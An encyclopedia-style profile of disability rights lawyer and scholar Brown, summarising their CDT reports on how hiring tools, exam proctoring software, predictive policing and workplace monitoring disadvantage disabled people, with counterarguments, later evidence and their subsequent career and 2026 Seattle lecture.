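Vendors usually train a hiring tool on a company's successful employees. A vendor might give the sales staff a personality test, compare the answers with their sales figures and find that the best sellers score high on optimism. The software then favors optimistic applicants. Someone with depression may get a low score even if they are very good at selling, and if few or none of the current staff have depression, the training data contain little that could correct the mistake. Résumé software can make a similar mistake when it treats a gap in work history as a bad sign, although the gap may be due to cancer treatment.

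This is known as screening out under the ADA. An employer may not use a criterion that screens out a disabled person, or tends to, unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A correlation with success is not enough to meet that standard. In California, Brown gave the example of a delivery company, which may test whether applicants can drive a truck but should not test their optimism or self-esteem. Even a relevant test can be unlawful if the applicant could do the job with a reasonable accommodation, such as a calculator for someone who scores badly on memory.

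The law also requires employers to make tests accessible or offer another way to be assessed. One game asks applicants to click on red dots but not green ones, which some color-blind people cannot do. Those applicants will know to ask for an alternative, but an autistic applicant may not know that software is scoring their eye contact in a video interview. The report therefore recommends that employers explain in advance what each tool measures. A separate ADA rule against medical examinations before a job offer may also cover personality tests based on methods for diagnosing mental illness.

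In a later interview, *Disability Justice and Tech*, Brown (2022) argued more broadly that all such programs measure people against a presumed norm, and that disabled people by definition fall outside it. This describes a tool trained on existing staff quite well, but it goes too far as a claim about all testing, since a driving test also holds people to a standard and many disabled applicants meet it.

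#### Why an audit can miss the problem

Vendors often check their tools for bias with the four-fifths rule. If a tool selects members of a protected group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the majority group, the vendor adjusts it. The report argues that this works badly for disability, because the same test affects different disabled people in completely different ways.

Suppose 100 disabled people apply, and 50 percent of nondisabled applicants pass. The test poses no special difficulty for 90 of the disabled applicants, and half of them, 45 people, pass. The other ten cannot use the test, and none of them pass. The disabled group's pass rate is 45 percent, or nine tenths of the nondisabled rate, so the tool satisfies the rule while rejecting all ten. With these numbers, the audit would not detect a problem until the test excluded more than 20 of the 100.

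Checking each disability separately helps only a little, because many applicants do not disclose a disability, the numbers for any one condition are often tiny, and people with the same diagnosis can perform quite differently. Brown told the California council about a state bill that would have protected employers from lawsuits if their tools passed certain statistical tests. The bill counted only groups that made up at least 2 percent of applicants, and most disabled workers have conditions rarer than that. The ADA protects individuals as well as groups. Brown wanted employers to examine how a tool could exclude people before using it, then fix the tool or offer an accommodation or alternative, and wanted the state to prohibit the tool's use if none of these worked.

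The argument shows that a good audit result cannot prove that a tool is fair. Statistical testing is still worth doing because a bad result is informative.

#### Whether software is fairer than people

Vendors frequently claim that their assessments are unbiased or reduce human bias, according to Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*. A program applies the same rules to everyone, and mood doesn't affect its decisions. CDT argues that software still reproduces the biases of the people who design its rules and choose its training data. Managers are also less likely to suspect a program of bias than to suspect a recruiter, and one commercial product can affect applicants at many companies. The report acknowledges that software may make hiring more consistent.

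This reply refutes the claim that software is neutral, but it does not show that software treats disabled applicants worse than human recruiters do. More recent evidence suggests that some software treats them better. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 language models constructed candidate profiles for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than otherwise identical nondisabled ones. In earlier experiments with human employers, disabled applicants received 41 percent fewer positive responses.

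That large difference favors the vendors but covers only part of the dispute. The profiles stated the disability openly and nobody had to play a game or face a camera, so the experiment could not detect the barriers that most concerned CDT. The experiment also supports the report's point about training. In ten pairs of models, the additional training that adapts a model to human preferences more than doubled the disability penalty while increasing the models' preference for women and Black candidates. A 6 percent shortfall would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

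### Later evidence and federal guidance

Neither CDT report measured how often the tools make mistakes. They rely on lawsuits, legal analysis and vendors' descriptions of their products. The most striking error rate in the benefits report appears in a footnote about unemployment insurance. Michigan's fraud detection system made about 48,000 accusations, and a state review later found that 93 percent of its fraud determinations were wrong. Tools for allocating home care may have a much lower error rate.

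In *Screened Out*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) studied disabled workers' own experiences with digital hiring assessments, which the 2020 report had mostly inferred from how the products work. CDT carried out the study with the worker organization Coworker.org and the American Association of People with Disabilities. According to Government Technology's *Digitized Discrimination*, the study found a variety of accessibility barriers and potentially discriminatory outcomes. These findings make the 2020 warnings more credible, but workers' accounts cannot establish how many qualified people a tool rejects.

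In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 federal and state court dockets about disability, unemployment and nutrition programs. The failures came from flawed data, poor design and inherent limits of the systems, all of which distorted the legal rules as agencies turned them into code. Gules-Guctas concludes that these are systemic failures of governance, not isolated glitches. Idaho's tool fits this description well, and the larger sample makes it harder to dismiss Idaho as an exception. But dockets include only the decisions that somebody challenged, so they are much better evidence of how tools fail than of how often they fail.

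The hiring report urged the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA against private employers, to update its guidance on hiring tools. Federal guidance now contains much of the report's reasoning, though no evidence shows that the report caused this. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* warns employers about tools that compare applicants with current successful staff, and about audits that treat disability as a single category. It was still on the department's website on July 1, 2026. The guidance is not binding, the department can withdraw it, and the department's enforcement covers only state and local government employers. The ADA's ban on screening out people with disabilities applies to public and private employers regardless of the guidance.

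## Surveillance research, public policy and teaching, 2021–2026

Brown's next large project at CDT dealt with technology that monitors people for longer than benefits and hiring software, which usually affects them when they apply or when an agency reassesses them. *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined this technology in schools, the criminal legal system, health care and the workplace. Brown's coauthors included Ridhi Shetty and Andrew Crawford, who had also worked on the benefits report, and Matthew Scherer, who specialized in workers' rights. CDT also issued a plain-language version, *Ableism And Disability Discrimination In Surveillance Technology* (2022). Brown drew its cover, which shows three people looking up at a prison, a hospital, a police station and a school.

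### How exam proctoring flags disabled students

When colleges moved their courses online in the spring of 2020, they could no longer supervise exams in person. Demand for proctoring software from companies such as ExamSoft and Proctorio spiked, according to Insight Into Diversity's *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology*. That November, Brown criticized the software in a CDT article, *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students*. The 2022 report discussed it at greater length.

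*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) divides remote proctoring into three types. A person can watch the student live, someone can review a recording later, or software can flag suspicious moments for a person to check.

An automated exam often begins with an identity check. The student looks into the webcam while the software detects a face and may compare it with a photo. It may check again later in case someone else has taken the student's place. During the exam, it can record video, sound, keystrokes, mouse movements and the screen. It searches this record for broken rules and behavior it treats as abnormal. According to Healthy Debate's *‘Foolproof’ exam software creating barriers for students with disabilities* (2021), such behavior can include slight movements of the eyes, head or body.

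Brown and colleagues argue that the software is more likely to flag disabled students because many of these signs are also signs of disability, or of the equipment and breaks that disabled students need:

| What the software checks | What it may flag | Why an honest student might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes and head | Looking away from the screen | An eye condition that causes uncontrolled movement |
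| The student's seat | Leaving the camera's view | A need for the bathroom or for medication |
| Sound | Speaking aloud | Dictation software |
| Open programs | Unauthorized software | A screen reader |
| The student's face | No match with the photo | Facial surgery, or a condition that affects facial structure |

In *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies*, a podcast by the Washington think tank CSIS, Brown objected that exam-monitoring software presumes a norm, as they did with hiring tools. The software treats any deviation from that norm as suspicious, so a disabled student must either disclose their disability beforehand and hope for an accommodation, or prove afterwards that they did not cheat.

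Instructors can also take the software's output too seriously. The Washington Post's *Cheating-detection companies made millions during the pandemic. Now students are fighting back* (2020) describes an associate professor in North Carolina who angrily told her class that one student had made 776 head and eye movements in six minutes, or more than two a second. No human supervisor would count them, and the total is poor evidence of cheating.

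#### Testimony and measurement

Courtney Bergan, who has post-traumatic stress disorder, low vision and a connective tissue disorder, took the law school admission test through the company ProctorU. Bergan had permission for extra time and for breaks to eat, use the restroom and take medication, but the remote proctor refused to let them leave the camera's view. By the last section, Bergan was clicking through answers just to finish. This was a serious failure, but a human proctor caused it by ignoring an accommodation. Bergan also has uncontrolled eye movements and reasonably feared that software would flag them in a later exam, but this had not happened.

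Exam rules can exclude people before any software flags them. In *Gordon v. State Bar of California*, three disabled law graduates sued because the state would not adapt its remote bar exam. One could not look at a screen for long periods and needed the exam on paper, and another needed unscheduled bathroom breaks. They offered to film their workspace with a second device and scan the bathroom with a webcam before using it. The bar insisted they take the exam in person during the pandemic. The case was still pending when the report appeared.

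The measured results in this part of the report mostly concern race and sex. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found them least accurate on women of color. Its 2022 results were much better, but neither test measured accuracy for disabled people. The report also explains convincingly why proctoring software would wrongly flag disabled students more often than others, but it gives no figures, and the size of the difference is unknown.

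#### The case for proctoring

Schools and vendors say that honest students need protection from cheats. ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, told Coda Story that cheating had risen dramatically during the pandemic and that a fair test environment is essential to equity in education. Vendors also say that the software only flags students and that an educator makes the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that the same companies had advertised automated "suspicion ratings" and the ability to detect cheating with AI.

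Some disabled students may prefer a remote exam. Proctorio argues in *Setting the Record Straight* that people can concentrate better in a quiet place of their choice, and quotes a nursing instructor at the University of Tampa who saw students with ADHD get higher scores. But Truthout reported complaints that Proctorio had flagged students with ADHD at Miami University. Both accounts could be true. The instructor's observation is also better evidence for taking exams at home than for monitoring them, though some schools might not allow home exams without monitoring.

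Brown and colleagues do not dispute that schools have an interest in preventing cheating. They ask schools to consult disabled people before buying monitoring software, commission outside audits, make accommodations easy to get and let students opt out of invasive systems. They address human review in the report's discussion of social media monitoring, where they argue that a reviewer can share the software's bias. Shetty said in the CSIS podcast that CDT supported a ban on automated proctoring, which goes further than these recommendations.

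An opt-out works well for a student who can take the exam another way at no disadvantage. It would not have helped the California graduates much, since their alternative was a crowded exam during a pandemic.

There is little sign that the basic method has changed since 2022. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, published in November 2025, still lists eye tracking as a common feature. It recommends that designers build in accessibility and privacy from the start and add calming routines for anxious students. The problems it addresses are much the same as those Brown raised in 2020, although individual schools may have changed their rules or dropped the software.

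### Policing, health care and work

The report's policing chapter describes a program in Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office kept secret lists of students it thought might commit crimes. In the podcast, Brown mistakenly placed the program in Broward County. A student could be listed for getting Ds, missing three or four days of school in a quarter or being a victim of domestic violence. These criteria can pick out disabled students without mentioning disability, because chronically ill students miss more school and students without the right support are likely to get worse grades. The report does not give the number of listed students who were disabled.

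Brown and colleagues want police to stop using discriminatory prediction tools and governments to spend more on social services. Brown does not think better data would be enough, because accuracy does not make a use of technology moral. In the CSIS podcast, Brown recalled that face recognition had let them unlock another Asian person's phone. A more accurate system would make fewer such errors, but it would also make it easier for police to identify peaceful protesters.

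On health care, the report discusses software that infers mental illness from what people write online. One experiment used Facebook posts and private messages to predict later diagnoses. Another predicted depression and post-traumatic stress disorder from Twitter posts, some written months before the person's first diagnosis of depression. Facebook was already scanning posts for signs of suicidal thoughts and sharing information with emergency responders, without asking users for specific consent.

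These experiments are evidence that prediction is possible, but the report's evidence of harm comes from disabled advocates' accounts. Some people with suicidal thoughts beg their friends not to report their posts, because Facebook may restrict their accounts and they would lose a place to ask for help. The report recommends that researchers and developers get meaningful consent before using people's posts to train such models, regularly remind people that they can withdraw, and delete their data if they do. It also recommends stopping insurers from using medical data to discriminate.

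Employers use software to track how fast people work and when they stop. The software can dock a warehouse worker's pay for resting or count the bathroom breaks of someone working from home. A worker with a bowel disease or chronic fatigue will look less productive by this measure even if their work is good. The report says that an employer violates the ADA if it uses such software without giving disabled workers a chance to request an accommodation.

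The report's personal story is about a less automated kind of surveillance. "Alma," an academic adviser with several disabilities, discovered that a supervisor was looking at their online calendar. After seeing that Alma took breaks between meetings, the supervisor began to manage their schedule and tasks closely. The health evidence is also indirect. Federal researchers had established the dangers of fatigue, repetitive motion and high-pressure work but had published nothing specifically on monitoring software. The report asks them to study it, and asks the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, to require employers to eliminate the software's harmful effects.

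### From CDT to economic policy

Brown was still policy counsel at CDT on August 9, 2022, when Lai and Engler (2022) introduced them by that title on *TechTank Podcast Episode 50*. By 2024 Brown had moved to the National Disability Institute as director of public policy. The National Federation of the Blind's *2024 Jacobus tenBroek Disability Law Symposium Digital Program* (2024) gives them the new title and lists someone else for CDT. Some pages still list the CDT job as current, including American University's profile, which also lists a course from fall 2024.

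Brown ran as a Democrat for the Maryland House of Delegates in District 7A in November 2022 and lost to Kathy Szeliga, a sitting delegate, and Ryan Nawrocki. Ballotpedia later listed Brown as a declared candidate in the same district's Democratic primary of June 23, 2026. A biography for a lecture Brown gave in May 2026 mentions that they have run for office in Maryland but does not mention a current campaign.

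The National Disability Institute works on the economic opportunities of disabled people, a recurring subject in Brown's earlier work on benefits and hiring. Brown also continued to work on technology, helping to lead a workshop on disability rights in AI governance at the 2024 symposium. Biographies from the institute and the Financial Health Network confirm Brown's job at the institute but do not describe any policy position Brown took in it.

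It is less clear whether or when the job ended. The institute's biography uses Brown's new name, so Brown was still there after the name change. Georgetown University's undated faculty page also lists the post as current. The biography for the May 2026 lecture doesn't mention the post, which may mean Brown had left by then.

Brown also served on the American Bar Association's Commission on Disability Rights and chaired a disability rights committee in the association's civil rights section. They were co-president of the Disability Rights Bar Association and by 2026 were its treasurer. They represent the Disability Justice Committee on the board of the National Lawyers Guild, a left-wing bar association.

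### Teaching

Brown was already teaching while working at CDT. In May 2022 they were an adjunct lecturer in disability studies and in women's and gender studies at Georgetown. They have also taught at Tufts, the University of Delaware and American University, where their fall 2024 course was about disabled people's protest.

By the spring of 2026 they were an assistant teaching professor of disability studies at Georgetown, where they had campaigned for disabled students as an undergraduate. Brown developed courses there on the neurodiversity movement, disability law and policy, and disability and critical race theory, according to *What Does Law Mean in Crisis?*, the University of Washington's announcement of the May lecture. Their research includes "carceral technology," the tools that institutions use to police and confine people.

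### The Seattle lecture

Brown gave the lecture, "What Does Law Mean in Crisis? How Crip Feminist Technoscience Will Save Us," at Town Hall Seattle on May 21, 2026. Crip feminist technoscience is a field of scholarship that treats disabled people as makers of technology and knowledge, not only as users or patients. "Crip" is a former insult that some disabled people have reclaimed.

The announcement described a discussion of the promises and failures of regulating automation and generative AI. According to the announcement, AI is accelerating state violence, including immigration enforcement, the criminalization of protest and genocide. These are all dangers from governments using existing AI, and the announcement does not discuss risks from more advanced systems.

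#### Law and technology as tools

According to Curry's report in Northwest Asian Weekly, Brown argued in the lecture that technology means any tool, not just a computer, and that law is a tool too. People can use either to harm disabled people. Brown also argued that people at the margins have always invented tools to survive crises and should help shape both law and technology.

The comparison works well for the cases Brown had studied. Idaho's budget formula was both a government rule and a spreadsheet, and the distinction made no difference to a person who lost care. The comparison works less well as a general theory, because people can challenge a law in court and vote out the politicians who passed it, but can seldom do either with a vendor's product. Brown's own reports call for laws to limit such products.

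#### Eugenics and prediction

Brown claimed that eugenics is accelerating. According to Curry, Brown's examples included forced sterilization in California prisons and immigration detention, technology companies' research on diagnosing people from their online behavior, government-funded tools for identifying people who might become violent, and the recent stabbing of a transgender student.

Whether this is right depends on what eugenics means. Historically, it has usually meant trying to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Forced sterilization clearly fits that definition, but software that detects depression does not. Curry's account, which is mostly paraphrase, also uses the word much more broadly, to mean dividing people into the worthy and the unworthy and treating the unworthy as less deserving of care or even life. All of Brown's examples could fit that definition, but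 so could most forms of serious prejudice. Calling a tool eugenic in this sense condemns it without explaining what it does.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. American states could not sterilize people as "feebleminded" until officials had tested and labeled them. Software that infers disabilities from ordinary posts could label far more people, including people who have no diagnosis or have chosen not to disclose one. An employer or landlord with access to the results could then reject them, without anyone involved intending anything eugenic.

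A defender of early detection would reply that a label can also lead to help. Someone who is becoming depressed may not recognize it, and a warning could get them treatment or prevent a suicide. Eugenicists wanted fewer disabled people to exist, whereas a doctor who screens for suicide risk is trying to keep a disabled person alive. This reply is strong when the patient agrees to the screening and only their doctor sees the result, but much weaker when a company scans everyone's posts and sends police to someone's home. The 2022 report made roughly this distinction by calling for consent and limits on data use, and its position is easier to defend than the lecture's broader claim.

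Predicting violence is harder to defend because serious violence is rare. Suppose 10 of a district's 100,000 students will commit a serious attack. A tool that identifies nine of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would flag about 1,000 harmless students, so more than 99 percent of its warnings would be wrong. Defenders can answer that a warning need only lead to a conversation or counseling, and that preventing one shooting would justify many such conversations and counseling sessions. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge research from Virginia that found no racial disparities in discipline among students referred for threat assessment.

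False warnings would probably fall heavily on disabled students, however. One study cited in the 2022 report found that schools referred special education students for threat assessment 3.9 times as often as other students. In one New Mexico district, disabled students made up 18 percent of students but were the subjects of 56 percent of assessments. People made these referrals, so the figures do not measure the accuracy of any software, and some of the gap may reflect real differences in behavior. The district assessed one autistic boy who had bitten and hit a teacher during a meltdown. But software trained on such referrals would learn to treat disability as a warning sign, which is a good reason to oppose it whether or not one calls it eugenics.
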